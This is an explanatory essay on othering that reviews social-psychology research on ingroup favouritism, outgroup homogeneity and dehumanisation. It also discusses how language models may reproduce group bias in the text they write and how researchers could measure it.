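# Othering in social psychology and in text written by language models

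## What othering means and how a language model writes about groups

Othering is the process of mentally classing a person or group as "not one of us". People classed this way come to seem fundamentally different from, and usually lesser than, an "us" that counts as normal. In psychology, a person's ingroup is the group they count as their own, and an outgroup is any other group. The term "othering" applies to colonial rule and the persecution of minorities, but also to a remark about the new family on the street. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to write from enormous collections of human text, so they may pick up human habits of describing outsiders.

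The phrase "not one of us" is popular rather than technical. Verywell Mind's *What is othering*, an explainer for general readers, uses it to describe what a person thinks when they look at someone else and deny any likeness. A more formal definition in Utrecht University's glossary, taken from a 2021 textbook on intercultural communication, describes othering as representing people as distant, alien or deviant, usually by treating the self as normal. The difference matters here because a representation, unlike a thought, exists in words or pictures, so a text can represent people as alien whatever its writer felt.

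### From sorting people to othering them

Everyone sorts people into groups, and most of this sorting is harmless. *Othering, an Analysis*, by the philosopher Lajos Brons (2015), describes a conversation that went beyond sorting. A Muslim Dutch teenager of Turkish descent assumed that Brons was a Christian. When Brons said he was an atheist, the teenager strongly disapproved, reasoning that right and wrong are God's commands, so a person without a God can have no morals.

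The statement "He is an atheist" only categorised Brons, and he agreed with it. Three further things turned it into othering. The teenager took his own case as the norm, assuming that all moral beliefs had to be religious because his were. This created distance between them, since Brons now seemed to lack something that ordinary people have. It also ranked Brons lower, because a person without morals is a worse person.

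Brons calls this "sophisticated" othering because the bad conclusion follows from an argument with a hidden flaw. In "crude" othering, the speaker assigns the defect without an argument, as in the old claim that women are irrational. Sophisticated othering can become crude when people keep repeating the conclusion but forget the argument.

Ranking is the least certain of the three ingredients. Brons thinks a group can also be portrayed as radically alien without being portrayed as inferior. The example is several scholars who argued that speakers of classical Chinese or Yucatec Maya think in terms of stuffs rather than objects, because nouns in those languages behave like "water" in English. On Brons's reading, these scholars had no wish to feel superior; they needed a very foreign mind as evidence for a theory. *Othering*, a glossary from the German university FAU, takes the stricter view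 that even admiring, exotic portraits always place the other below the dominant society. "Always" seems too strong given Brons's example, but the glossary is right that praise can other people, so counting only insults will miss some othering.

### A short history of the idea

The idea of othering is older than the word. In a passage on master and slave from 1807, Hegel described a self that becomes conscious of itself by meeting another and excluding it. Simone de Beauvoir built on this in *The Second Sex* (1949), which argues that society treats man as the norm and woman as the Other. She thought the pattern did not start with the sexes. She found it in pairs such as day and night, and concluded, in Brons's translation, that "No group ever defines itself without simultaneously positing the Other facing itself." That is a broad claim to base on myths and philosophy. Psychologists later tested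 a related claim by dividing strangers into groups on trivial grounds.

Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978) applied the idea to a region of the world. Said argued that European writers had created an "Orient" that was strange, simple and faintly diseased. He compared this Orient to a stage set up entirely for Europe's benefit.

*Othering, identity formation and agency*, by the sociologist Jensen (2011), traces the systematic use of the word "othering" to "The Rani of Sirmur", a 1985 essay by the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak. Spivak read letters from the archives of British rule in India. In one, a captain describes riding around the Himalayan region of Sirmur to let the inhabitants know whose subjects they are. In another, a general writes that the highlanders have the brutality of primitive times and the depravity of modern ones, but the virtues of neither. In a third, the East India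 Company's Board of Control argues for keeping knowledge and technology from the Indian army. Jensen sees in these letters a display of power, a judgement of moral inferiority and a claim to own knowledge.

Jensen's own definition keeps the colonial emphasis on power. It describes othering as something powerful groups do through discourse, meaning talk and writing in the widest sense. They define a weaker group into existence by reducing it to a few bad or troublesome traits. This makes the powerful groups' position look legitimate and shapes how members of the weaker group come to see themselves.

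Critics have objected that such theories allow only two positions, self and other, and treat the people being othered as passive. Jensen's fieldwork partly supports this objection, because it shows that a hostile description does not by itself determine how the people described respond. Jensen spent time in Danish youth clubs and a social project, and interviewed 23 young men from ethnic minorities whom the Danish media often portrayed as criminal and sexually threatening. Some adopted the stereotype as a style and used online names such as "Thug-gangsta". Others rejected it and insisted that they were normal, though none of them called himself a Dane.

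*Belonging without Othering* (2024), by john a. powell and Stephen Menendian, uses the term most broadly, for any set of processes or structures that denies people full membership in society, or human dignity, because of their group. Othering can be unintentional, and it can be based on religion, sex, race, class, caste, disability, sexual orientation or skin tone, among other grounds. According to powell and Menendian, no group is the outsider in every known society, so groups become the other through this process and not because of any trait they have.

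Othering may be too broad a term to explain much. If caste in India, prejudice against Muslims in France and the confinement of women to the home are all othering, the label does not explain why a particular group became the target, or why people pity one outgroup and fear another. In reply, powell and Menendian argue that the word names what different prejudices have in common without erasing their differences, and that narrower words mislead. For instance, commentators call hostility to Muslims "racism", though Islam is a religion.

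That reply justifies using "othering" as a heading for these prejudices, but the term doesn't explain them. Finding out whether they share mechanisms requires studies of individual mechanisms.

### Marked and unmarked groups

Ordinary vocabulary shows one such mechanism. Linguists call a term marked when it picks out a special case and unmarked when it stands for the default. *Othering in the context of migration*, a German-language article, gives the example of "migrant" and "non-migrant". It argues that being a non-migrant is a privilege because the category carries no particular meaning and hardly anyone notices it. People see non-migrants as varied, but they already have an idea of what a migrant is.

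A local newspaper might report that a migrant bus driver won the lottery. If the driver weren't a migrant, the newspaper would just write "a bus driver", and readers would assume as much. The first headline isn't unkind, but it makes the driver's origin part of the story, and many such headlines together present non-migrants as the ordinary case.

*Centering the Margins* (2023), a paper on software that detects abusive language, draws on disability studies to argue that the modern notion of "normal" developed alongside statistics. It treats the outlier, a data point far from the rest, as a further tool of othering. Calling something an outlier only describes its distance from the rest, but it becomes othering when somebody reads "far from the average" as "not as people should be". This connection matters for language models because they are statistical summaries of what people have written,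 and writers habitually don't mention what they take to be the default.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in some text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. The pieces are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. After "The bus driver opened the", a model might give "door" a probability of 70 per cent and "window" 5 per cent, and spread the remainder over tens of thousands of other tokens. (These figures are only illustrative.) To write, the program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and computes again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps, each taken given everything before it:

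P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the program over a vast amount of text, including books, news, websites and forum posts. At each position, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If "migrant" appears near "crime" in the training text more often than "bus driver" does, the adjusted numbers will reflect that, and so will the sentences the program produces, even though nobody wrote a rule about migrants.

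A model with only this training is a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because the web also contains lists of questions.

Developers turn a base model into a usable chatbot by training it further on sample conversations in which the replies follow instructions, and on judgements, from people or another model, about which of two replies is better. This makes the preferred kind of reply more probable. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using a model tuned in this way. Developers tune models partly to make abuse rare. Raters can easily spot an insult, but a rater who sees one pleasant story about a migrant at a time is unlikely to notice that all the stories are the same. Tuning could therefore plausibly remove open hostility and leave subtler patterns in place.

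Many studies of how models write about groups put a persona in the prompt, which is the text that a user or researcher supplies. The persona may be an imagined person for the model to describe, such as a retired teacher from Lagos, or a role for it to speak in, such as a voter for a certain party. The two kinds need different interpretations because a harsh sentence about the teacher is in the model's default voice, while a harsh sentence written as the voter may accurately imitate what such voters write.

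When a base model continues a sentence that begins "We are", it follows the pattern of the many people who have begun sentences that way, usually to write about their own families, firms, teams or countries. The "we" does not refer to a group that includes the model.

A language model picks its tokens partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. A single nasty or kind sentence is therefore weak evidence of how the model writes about a group. Researchers usually collect hundreds or thousands of outputs from prompts that differ only in the group they name, then compare the outputs for each group.

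### Four meanings of transfer

The claim that othering transfers from people to models could mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Othering could mean that the model's text rates "them" worse than "us". A researcher would test this by having the model finish many sentences about each group and counting how many are favourable or unfavourable. This corresponds to the ranking in the teenager's verdict on Brons, and is the easiest of the four meanings to measure.

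Othering could also mean that the text treats some groups as a special case. Suppose a model asked for a story about a bus driver writes about traffic and a lost umbrella, but when asked for a story about a migrant bus driver, it writes about a long journey, an accent and gratitude. The second plot centres on the driver's origin, even though every sentence may be warm and the story could contain more favourable sentences than the first.

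A model might instead make the members of a group seem alike. A single story can't show this, but a researcher could compare, say, fifty stories about migrant drivers with fifty about drivers whose origin isn't mentioned, and check whether the stories about migrants resemble each other more closely. This sameness is close to the reduction in Jensen's definition, except that the repeated traits don't have to be bad. For example, the model might make every migrant hard-working and grateful.

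The remaining meaning of othering concerns its effect on readers. In *Us vs. Them*, the Canadian Museum for Human Rights says othering reduces empathy, prevents real dialogue and, at the extreme, lets one group deny that another is human. If a model's text has these effects, its readers should become more willing to dismiss the group it describes. Counting words cannot establish this, and Jensen's young men are a reason not to assume it, so testing it requires showing people the text and measuring what they think or do afterwards.

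None of the four requires the model to belong to a group, want its own side to win or dislike anybody. Brons distinguishes recognizing that someone is not oneself, attributing otherness to that person, and the motive for doing so or the benefit from it, such as a better opinion of oneself. The three tend to occur together in people, but a text can contain the attribution alone. The general's letter about the highlanders still presents them as treacherous and depraved to anyone who reads it, though the general and his feelings about them are long gone.

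## Experiments on how people sort others into us and them

Around 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel asked how little has to divide two groups before their members treat each other unequally. According to Reicher (2016), he planned to start with groups so meaningless that nobody would discriminate, then add conditions until somebody did. To his surprise, people discriminated even in these first groups.

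### The minimal group experiments

*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) reports experiments on boys of 14 and 15 from a school in Bristol. In one experiment the boys guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen. In another they chose which they liked better of abstract paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately that he was an overestimator or an underestimator, or that he belonged to the Klee group or the Kandinsky group. The boys thought the groups were based on their answers, but the experimenters had assigned them at random.

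Next, each boy worked alone through a booklet, dividing small sums of real money between two other boys. He knew only their code numbers and their groups, and he could never give anything to himself. Each page showed a matrix, a row of paired amounts from which he had to choose one pair. Here is every second pair from one of the matrices, in points worth a tenth of a penny each:

| To a member of his own group | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
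|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a member of the other group | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 25 |

A boy who wanted the most for his own group would choose the right-hand end, where its member gets 19 points. That choice also takes the most money from the experimenters, a total of 44 points, but it leaves the outgroup member six points ahead. At the left-hand end, the ingroup member gets only 7 points but is six points ahead. A boy who chooses a pair to the left of the middle therefore gives up money for his own group to keep it ahead of the other.

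A single choice might only reflect a habit of marking one side of the page, so the booklets also contained the same matrix with the groups swapped. In that version, the right-hand end gives the ingroup member 25 points and the outgroup member 19, which maximizes the ingroup's points, its lead over the outgroup and the combined total. The difference between a boy's answers to the two versions, which psychologists call a pull score, shows how strongly the lead itself attracted him.

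Most boys favoured their own group when dividing the money. The combined total for both groups had no significant effect on their choices, and their own group's gain had some effect. The clearest influence was the gap between the groups, which they tried to widen in their own group's favour even when this left their group with less money. However, they rarely favoured their group as much as they could. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, describe fairness as an influential strategy too, and many choices were a compromise between an even split and giving their own group more.

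On some pages, the boys divided money between two members of the same group. They chose smaller totals when both recipients were outgroup members than when both were ingroup members, although a larger total would have cost their own group nothing. In 1973 Billig and Tajfel removed the supposed shared taste in paintings. They told participants that the groups had been assigned at random, and participants still favoured their own group.

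The participants may only have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, since a group label was almost the only information they had. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of social psychology's best-known experiments, adds that people normally divide money by merit, need or past dealings, and that the design removes all of these. Tajfel and Turner had answered an earlier version of the objection. In reports after the sessions, very few participants showed any awareness of the hypothesis, and those few did not always act on it. A hint about groups could also have prompted the boys to cooperate or share fairly, so the objection alone does not explain why they competed instead.

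That is a good answer to the objection that the experimenters created the result, but it doesn't show that people behave this way when they know more about each other. The labels may also carry some meaning of their own. Hong and Ratner (2021), in *Minimal but Not Meaningless*, found that a seemingly arbitrary label such as "overestimator" can suggest what sort of person someone is, whether or not that person is in one's own group.

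### Social identity and self-categorisation

Tajfel had no ready explanation for the boys' choices until he and John Turner produced social identity theory four years later. The theory assumes that people want to think well of themselves, and that part of their self-image, called their social identity, comes from the groups they belong to. Since people judge a group by comparing it with others, they can improve their self-image by finding or creating a difference in their group's favour. Money was the only scale of comparison in the booklets, which would explain why the boys cared more about their group's lead than about the amount.

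The theory predicts that people will look down on another group only if they identify with their own, see the other group as a relevant comparison, and care about whatever they are comparing. Turner tested this with 144 male undergraduates, who discussed an issue in groups of three, supposedly as a test of verbal intelligence, and then rated their own and another group's work. Arts students, who believed that verbal intelligence was important for them, favoured their own group more than science students did.

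The role of self-esteem is less clear. Lemyre and Smith found that discriminating between minimal groups raised participants' self-esteem, while completing an experimental task did not. But their results also suggest that being sorted into groups threatened self-esteem. If so, discrimination in these experiments may restore self-esteem that the procedure had lowered, rather than reflect a general wish to feel superior.

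Real groups also differ in status. Tajfel and Turner cite evidence that members of subordinate groups, including Black Americans, French Canadians and Maori, had often rated the dominant group above their own. Later studies of the same groups found growing pride instead, often while their material position was improving. Tajfel and Turner argue that people tend to accept a low ranking while it seems legitimate and unalterable, and start to build a more positive identity once they question it. The Bristol boys had no such ranking to accept or reject, so a minimal group experiment alone cannot predict how members of a long-subordinated group will judge themselves.

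Turner then turned to a more basic question: when do people see themselves as a group at all? Self-categorisation theory, which Turner and colleagues set out in 1987, holds that people can perceive themselves either as unique individuals or as members of a group, as Yao (2020), in *Self-Categorization Theory*, summarises it. Which of these happens depends partly on who else is around. According to the theory's meta-contrast principle, which 1Cademy's *Comparative Fit of Self-Categories (Metacontrast)* states briefly, people are more likely to see a collection as a group when its members differ less from each other than from everyone else in view. As a ratio:

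meta-contrast ratio = mean difference between groups ÷ mean difference within groups

Suppose six people rate a proposal on a scale from 1 to 9. Three answer 1, 2 and 3, and the other three answer 7, 8 and 9. Pairing each person in one trio with each person in the other gives nine differences, which average 6. Within each trio, the differences are 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.33. The ratio of the average difference between trios to the average difference within them is 6 ÷ 1.33 = 4.5, so an observer would easily see two groups.

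If the second trio had answered 4, 5 and 6, the average difference between the trios would be 3 and the ratio only 2.25. The people at 1, 2 and 3 would look less like a group, even though their own answers had not changed.

The ratio is only part of the theory, because people also prefer categories that come easily to mind and fit what they already believe. The ratio does not include liking or disliking. It describes how people might come to see a distance between "us" and "them" without the ranking that Brons found in the teenager's verdict on atheists.

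### Favouring one's own and harming others

A boy who gives his own side 12 points and the other side 11 has discriminated, but he may not wish the other side any harm. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argues that much discrimination occurs without hatred of outsiders, because people reserve trust, sympathy and help for their own group.

Brewer's best evidence comes from a study with Donald Campbell of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost every group rated itself above all the others on traits such as honesty and friendliness. The correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders was essentially zero. It should have been positive if attachment to one's own group and rejection of others were aspects of the same thing.

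Brewer also cites minimal group experiments in which participants distributed costs or unpleasant outcomes instead of money. The favouritism almost disappeared, which suggests that people will help their own side but hesitate to hurt the other. Pechar and Kranton's 2017 review of four decades of minimal group studies makes this evidence less secure. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, reports that the review found only a few studies that confirmed the difference between handing out good and bad outcomes, while others found none.

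The boys' choices in the original matrices are also hard to explain on Brewer's view. A boy who only wanted to help his own group had no reason to give up some of its money to keep it ahead of the other group. Boys who did this need not have hated the other group, since they may have treated the booklet as a contest and wanted to win, but they wanted more than to help their own group.

Brewer argues that favouritism can do harm. Studies in the United States and Europe have found that people are less likely to help outsiders in ambiguous situations or to give them the benefit of the doubt. Favouritism can also turn into hatred, for instance when a group treats its own customs as moral law, when it feels threatened, or when leaders stir up fear of outsiders to gain power.

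In a South African study by Duckitt and Mphuthing (1998), Black Africans who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes towards Afrikaners, but not towards English Whites or Whites in general. The researchers concluded that group attachment goes together with hostility where people perceive a conflict, and that the two are otherwise largely independent. A study that reports only the gap between attitudes to "us" and "them" can't show whether attachment comes with hostility, so researchers need to measure warmth towards the ingroup and hostility towards the outgroup separately.

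The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi proposed instead that people favour their own group because they expect its members to favour them in return. In the Bristol experiments no boy could pay himself, but each boy's earnings depended on what the others gave him, so each would gain from his fellow members if everyone favoured his own group. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a 2015 review by Everett, Faber and Crockett, describes a test in which Yamagishi and colleagues repeated the original procedure but told some participants that they would receive a fixed sum whatever the others decided. Those participants showed no ingroup favouritism.

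This is a serious problem for the idea that a label alone makes people care more about their own side. But expected reciprocity doesn't easily explain the boys' interest in the gap between what fellow members and outsiders received. Someone hoping for a favour in return should give fellow members as much as possible, which in the matrix above means 19 points, even if an outsider gets 25.

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined studies in which people could give up something of their own to benefit somebody else. People cooperated more with ingroup members than with outgroup members, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision about an ingroup member would be more generous than one about an outgroup member about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no favouritism.

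The effect was stronger when both people knew that they shared a group than when only one of them did, as Yamagishi's account predicts, because people can't expect a favour from someone who doesn't know they share a group. The meta-analysis also supports Brewer, since participants cooperated more with the ingroup rather than less with the outgroup. These were mostly economic games, though, in which participants could withhold money but had few ways to insult, exclude or injure anyone.

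Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025) questioned whether the experiments need groups at all. Two boys in the Klee group also share a preference, and two people assigned to the same group by a coin toss also share a result. To separate this similarity from group membership, the researchers gave instructions that never mentioned groups and had participants divide money between someone whose arbitrary choice or coin result matched their own and someone whose did not.

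Ramsey's *Group bias and discrimination* reports a pattern similar to the classic one in online experiments with 238 British participants each. In a simpler task, people gave 43.1 per cent more money to someone whose judgement had matched theirs. One possible reason, according to the University of Sydney press release *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025), is that noticing a difference often produces a conflict signal in the brain and negative feelings, while noticing sameness may do the reverse.

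Billig and Tajfel had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1973, after finding that people discriminated more when they were randomly assigned to groups than when they were similar but not grouped. Both findings can be right if similarity produces some favouritism and a group label adds more. Ramsey does not claim that groups are unimportant, but the new experiments make it harder to attribute the whole effect to social identity, because a participant who favours a lone stranger with the same coin result has no group to feel proud of.

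The effect extends beyond British schoolboys. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Spuntrup (2025) used webcams to follow participants' eye movements as they made their choices. They found favouritism in every country, but its strength varied. An earlier comparison found more favouritism in the United States than in Japan. The size of the effect in one country is therefore a poor guide to its size in another.

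Minimal groups are most useful for ruling out explanations of bias. As Dunham (2018) points out in *Mere Membership*, a child's bias towards a group they have only just joined cannot come from years of learning about it. A bias that appears only between real groups may depend on history, media or parents. Straka, Jordan and Osornio (2025) cite a direct comparison in children, whose bias was stronger for gender than for minimal groups, but about as strong for race as for minimal groups. Biases of similar strength can still have different causes. A child could favour a minimal group because it is new and the only one available, and a racial group because of what adults have said.

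### Why outsiders seem alike

Othering can also mean treating outsiders as interchangeable. Quattrone and Jones (1980) studied this with students at two New Jersey universities, Princeton and Rutgers. The students watched a video of a young man making a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music. The experimenters told them that he attended one of the two universities, and the students estimated how many other students at that university would make the same choice.

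Students generalised more from one man's choice to his fellow students when he came from the other university, especially when they had no strong expectations beforehand. This is the outgroup homogeneity effect, in which people see members of an outgroup as more alike than members of their own group. The experiment included students from both universities, so it could separate the effect of being an outsider from the effect of attending a particular university. It could not show what happens when one group has much more power than the other.

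Patricia Linville's explanation was familiarity. People usually meet more members of their own group, in more situations, and so remember more varied examples. To measure this, Linville, Fischer and Salovey (1989) asked people how the members of a group were spread over the levels of a trait, such as from very unfriendly to very friendly. They then calculated the probability that two randomly chosen members would fall at different levels:

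probability of differentiation = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Each p is the share of the group that a person places at one level. If they spread a group evenly over five levels, the result is 1 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.8. If they put 80 per cent of a second group at one level and 20 per cent at another, the result is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, which means they see the second group as much more uniform.

Students and elderly people each saw more variety in their own age group. Male and female students, who knew plenty of people of both sexes, showed no such difference between the sexes. Students also came to see more variety among their classmates as a course went on. These results fit the idea that people see more variety in a group because they know it well, though they may also have other reasons to notice it, such as a wish to see themselves as individuals.

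Familiarity could also explain why a 1992 review by Ostrom and Sedikides found much better evidence for the effect in real groups than in minimal ones. A boy in the Klee group knows no more about the other Klee boys than about the Kandinsky boys. A label alone may be enough to make people favour their own group, but it seems to take more than a label to make them see the other group as all alike.

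Fabio Lorenzi-Cioldi argued that when groups differ in status, people often don't see their own group as the more varied one. In memory experiments he ran with Alice Eagly and Tracie Stewart (1995), both men and women tended to mix up women with one another more than they mixed up men. Familiarity alone should lead each group to see itself as more varied. It can't easily explain the women's errors, because women know other women at least as well as men do.

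Lorenzi-Cioldi explains this by the way societies present groups, with high-status groups shown as distinct individuals and low-status groups as people who share a group character. Members of low-status groups learn this picture too. It resembles the contrast between unmarked and marked groups, and it could matter for text from language models, which have no ingroup of their own to be more familiar with than other groups.

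Gender is a difficult test case, though, because men and women differ in many ways besides status. Low-status groups are also often small, and group size separately affects how uniform a group seems to its members. When Simon and Brown (1987) created minimal groups of unequal size, members of the smaller group saw their own group as more uniform than the larger one.

Ana Guinote, Charles Judd and Markus Brauer (2002) avoided some of these problems by creating the difference in power themselves. They assigned participants to more or less powerful groups, then had observers who did not know which group had power judge their behaviour. The observers saw more variety among the powerful participants. This suggests that powerful people may actually behave more variably, perhaps because they need to pay less attention to what others expect of them.

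If having little power makes people behave more alike, an observer who sees a low-status group as more uniform may be partly right about its behaviour but wrong about the cause, mistaking an effect of the group's weak position for a shared nature. An hour-long experiment can show that power affects how much people vary, but not how much of the sameness people see in women, migrants or the poor comes from that effect and how much comes from stereotypes.

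## Experiments on how othering makes people easier to dismiss

The Bristol boys gave outsiders less money, but nothing they did suggests that they thought of the other group as less human. Some psychologists believe that people do sometimes see others as less human, which they call dehumanisation, and that this makes it easier to ignore, exploit or attack them. Dehumanisation can be as open as calling people vermin or as subtle as assuming that foreigners feel less nostalgia. People clearly judge some groups more harshly than others and care less about what happens to them, but psychologists still disagree about whether dehumanisation is the reason.

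### Labels and permission to harm

In a 1975 experiment by Bandura, Underwood and Fromson, participants supervised groups of students in another room and punished their mistakes with electric shocks, choosing the strength of each shock. The students and the shocks were fictitious. Beforehand, some participants overheard the group described as animal-like and rotten. *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) reports that participants gave stronger shocks to groups they had heard described in dehumanising terms.

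The participants never met the students, so a few words were enough to change how they treated the students. "Animal-like" suggests something less than human, while "rotten" suggests a bad person who deserves to suffer, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Much of the later research has the same problem.

Bandura came to see dehumanisation as one of several ways people avoid feeling guilty. He argued that people normally refrain from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but can switch off this self-condemnation through a process he called moral disengagement. His *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002) describes how people present harm as honourable, give it a sanitised name, compare it with something worse, pass the responsibility to others, play down the damage, or blame and dehumanise the victims. A pilot who calls civilian deaths "collateral damage" can therefore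 feel innocent without dehumanising the victims.

In Susan Opotow's 1990 account of moral exclusion, most people apply their rules of fairness only within some boundary, and anyone outside it is morally excluded. Officials demolishing a home looks like an injustice if the person who lives there is inside the boundary, but may look like routine planning if that person is outside it. Moral exclusion does not require hatred, so it describes dismissal well, but it began as a theoretical framework rather than an experimental result. In a doctoral thesis on dehumanisation and killing, Webber (2014) points out that earlier studies also leave some doubt about whether dehumanising people causes others to exclude and harm them.

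### Denying outsiders complex emotions

Around 2000 the Belgian psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens began to look for a milder form of dehumanisation, which he called infrahumanisation, in places without war or open hatred. Leyens, Paladino and colleagues (2000), in *The emotional side of prejudice*, started from the idea that people regard "secondary" emotions, such as love, hope, contempt and resentment, as typically human, but think animals also have "primary" emotions, such as joy, surprise, fear and anger. If people see their own group as more fully human than other groups, they should credit it with more secondary emotions, but not with more primary ones.

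In early studies with students from the Canary Islands and mainland Spain, each group thought secondary emotions were more typical of its own members, but attributed primary emotions about equally to both groups. The bias also covered unpleasant emotions such as bitterness, which people who merely disliked outsiders should readily attribute to them. Leyens and his colleagues therefore concluded that the bias was different from dislike.

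Infrahumanisation also seemed to affect behaviour. *Emotional prejudice can lead to infra-humanisation* (Demoulin, Rodriguez-Torres and colleagues, 2004) reports that people cooperated less with an outgroup member who expressed secondary emotions than with an ingroup member who used the same words. It also reports the bias in both high- and low-status groups, even when the groups were not in conflict. In a Portuguese study that Kteily and colleagues cite, participants who infrahumanised Turks were more likely to oppose Turkey's entry into the European Union.

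An unpleasant emotion may still reflect well on the person who feels it, which weakens the argument that infrahumanisation differs from dislike. People think better of a wrongdoer who shows remorse, for example, so participants may have attributed remorse to their own group because it made the group look good, rather than because they saw it as distinctly human.

Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, checked how common this problem was. They asked 600 people to rate 250 emotions. A third of the participants judged how uniquely human each emotion was, another third judged how pleasant it was to feel, and the rest judged how kind a person was likely to be if they regularly felt it. In 79.6 per cent of 152 earlier studies, at least some of the secondary emotions were rated as kinder than the primary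 ones they were compared with. This was true of 21 of the 22 studies in the ten most cited papers.

They also tested whether the flaw matters. They asked 140 right-wing British Christians how strongly Christians and Muslims typically feel various emotions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of the emotions came from the earlier study with the worst match in kindness between secondary and primary emotions, and the others from the study with the best match. These were the average ratings:

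| Emotions | Christians | Muslims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly matched, secondary | 70.2 | 60.6 | 9.6 |
| Badly matched, primary | 63.9 | 63.2 | 0.7 |
| Well matched, secondary | 66.7 | 62.1 | 4.6 |
| Well matched, primary | 65.7 | 61.4 | 4.3 |

Infrahumanisation is the difference between the two gaps:

infrahumanisation = gap in secondary emotions − gap in primary emotions

This is about 9 points with the badly matched emotions, but less than half a point and statistically indistinguishable from zero with the well-matched ones.

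This is strong evidence that the choice of words can produce the effect, but it is a single comparison between two religious groups. It doesn't show that all 121 flawed studies reached the wrong conclusion, and Bunce and colleagues don't claim that it does. About 16 per cent of the studies had the opposite flaw, with primary emotions that were kinder than the secondary ones. Infrahumanisation in those studies would be harder to explain as a preference for kind emotions. Even with the well-matched words, participants thought Muslims felt both primary and secondary emotions less strongly than Christians, though they didn't single out the secondary ones.

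### People as animals and people as machines

In *Dehumanization* (2006), Haslam extended the idea from emotions to character and distinguished two senses of being human. The first covers traits that separate people from animals, including civility, refinement, rationality and maturity. Denying people these traits likens them to animals. The second covers traits that are typical of people whether or not animals share them, such as warmth, emotional depth and an open mind. Denying people these traits likens them to objects or machines.

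The distinction helps to explain prejudices that look quite different. In an Italian study, participants saw Haitians as uncivilised, denying them traits of the first kind, and Japanese people as cold, denying them traits of the second. The more strongly participants denied a group these traits, the less willing they were to help earthquake victims in that group's country.

Haslam based his lists on the traits that people rated as uniquely or typically human, and most of these traits are flattering. Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021) argued in *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics* that this was because of how researchers had asked about the traits. A human seems rational and polite compared with a gorilla, but might seem jealous, selfish and corrupt compared with an angel. Enock and colleagues had 30 people rate how human 60 traits were in comparison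 with other species, robots and angels, and the participants associated both pleasant and unpleasant traits with humans.

In seven further experiments, participants answered questions about their own group and about political opponents, immigrants or criminals. They attributed more of the desirable human traits to their own group and more of the undesirable ones to the outgroup. Calling immigrants corrupt and cunning doesn't deny that they are human, since people mostly attribute these traits to humans. In a later study of punishment, *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, Brennan, Enock and Over (2024) found that it mattered how undesirable the traits were, not how human they were.

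Jeroen Vaes, who had worked with Leyens on infrahumanisation, replied in *Dehumanization after all* (2023) that a short, fixed list of traits is a poor test because people disagree about which traits are human and how typical each one is of a group. His two studies used more traits, accounted for these disagreements and controlled for how desirable each trait was. He still found dehumanisation beyond the general preference for one's own group.

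The disagreement is partly about measurement, and neither side has settled it. The critics have shown that much of the older evidence could reflect ordinary preference rather than dehumanisation. Vaes's studies suggest that an effect may remain after researchers account for preference, but it is unlikely to be large, because it appears under one careful method and disappears under another.

### Warmth, competence and disgust

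The stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002, tries to explain why people pity some outgroups and envy others. It assumes that people ask two things about a group: whether it means them well, which the model calls warmth, and whether it can act on its intentions, which the model calls competence. The answers give four combinations, each with its own emotion. The groups below are the American examples that Harris and Fiske (2006), in *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low*, used:

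| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| High warmth | Pity: elderly and disabled people | Pride: the middle class, Olympic athletes |
| Low warmth | Disgust: homeless people, drug addicts | Envy: rich people, business professionals |

According to the model, people respect but dislike the groups they envy, and feel goodwill but not respect towards the groups they pity. They feel neither respect nor goodwill towards groups that disgust them. People can also feel disgust towards objects, so Harris and Fiske predicted that people would dehumanise these groups in particular.

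The researchers showed 48 photographs of people from the eight groups to ten Princeton students in a brain scanner. The students saw each photograph for six seconds, then chose which of the four emotions it evoked. The researchers focused on the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that tends to become active when people think about other people. It responded significantly to photographs of the groups that evoked pride, envy and pity, but not to photographs of homeless people and drug addicts. Those photographs instead coincided with activity in the insula and amygdala, which other researchers had linked to disgust and fear.

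This result became a popular illustration of dehumanisation, often in a stronger form than the data support. The disgust groups still produced a response, but it was weaker. In the area that the other three emotions had all activated, Harris and Fiske found a peak t value of 2.79 for disgust, compared with 3.55 to 4.27 for the others. With ten participants, the disgust value missed the strict 1 per cent threshold they used (about 3.25) but would have met the more usual 5 per cent one (about 2.26). The region is also active in other kinds of thinking, so a weak response doesn't prove that the students failed to see a person.

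It also doesn't fit easily with what people say about these groups. In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, the psychologist Harriet Over (2021) notes that people often criticise drug addicts for being greedy and lacking self-control. Both criticisms are claims about what goes on in an addict's mind.

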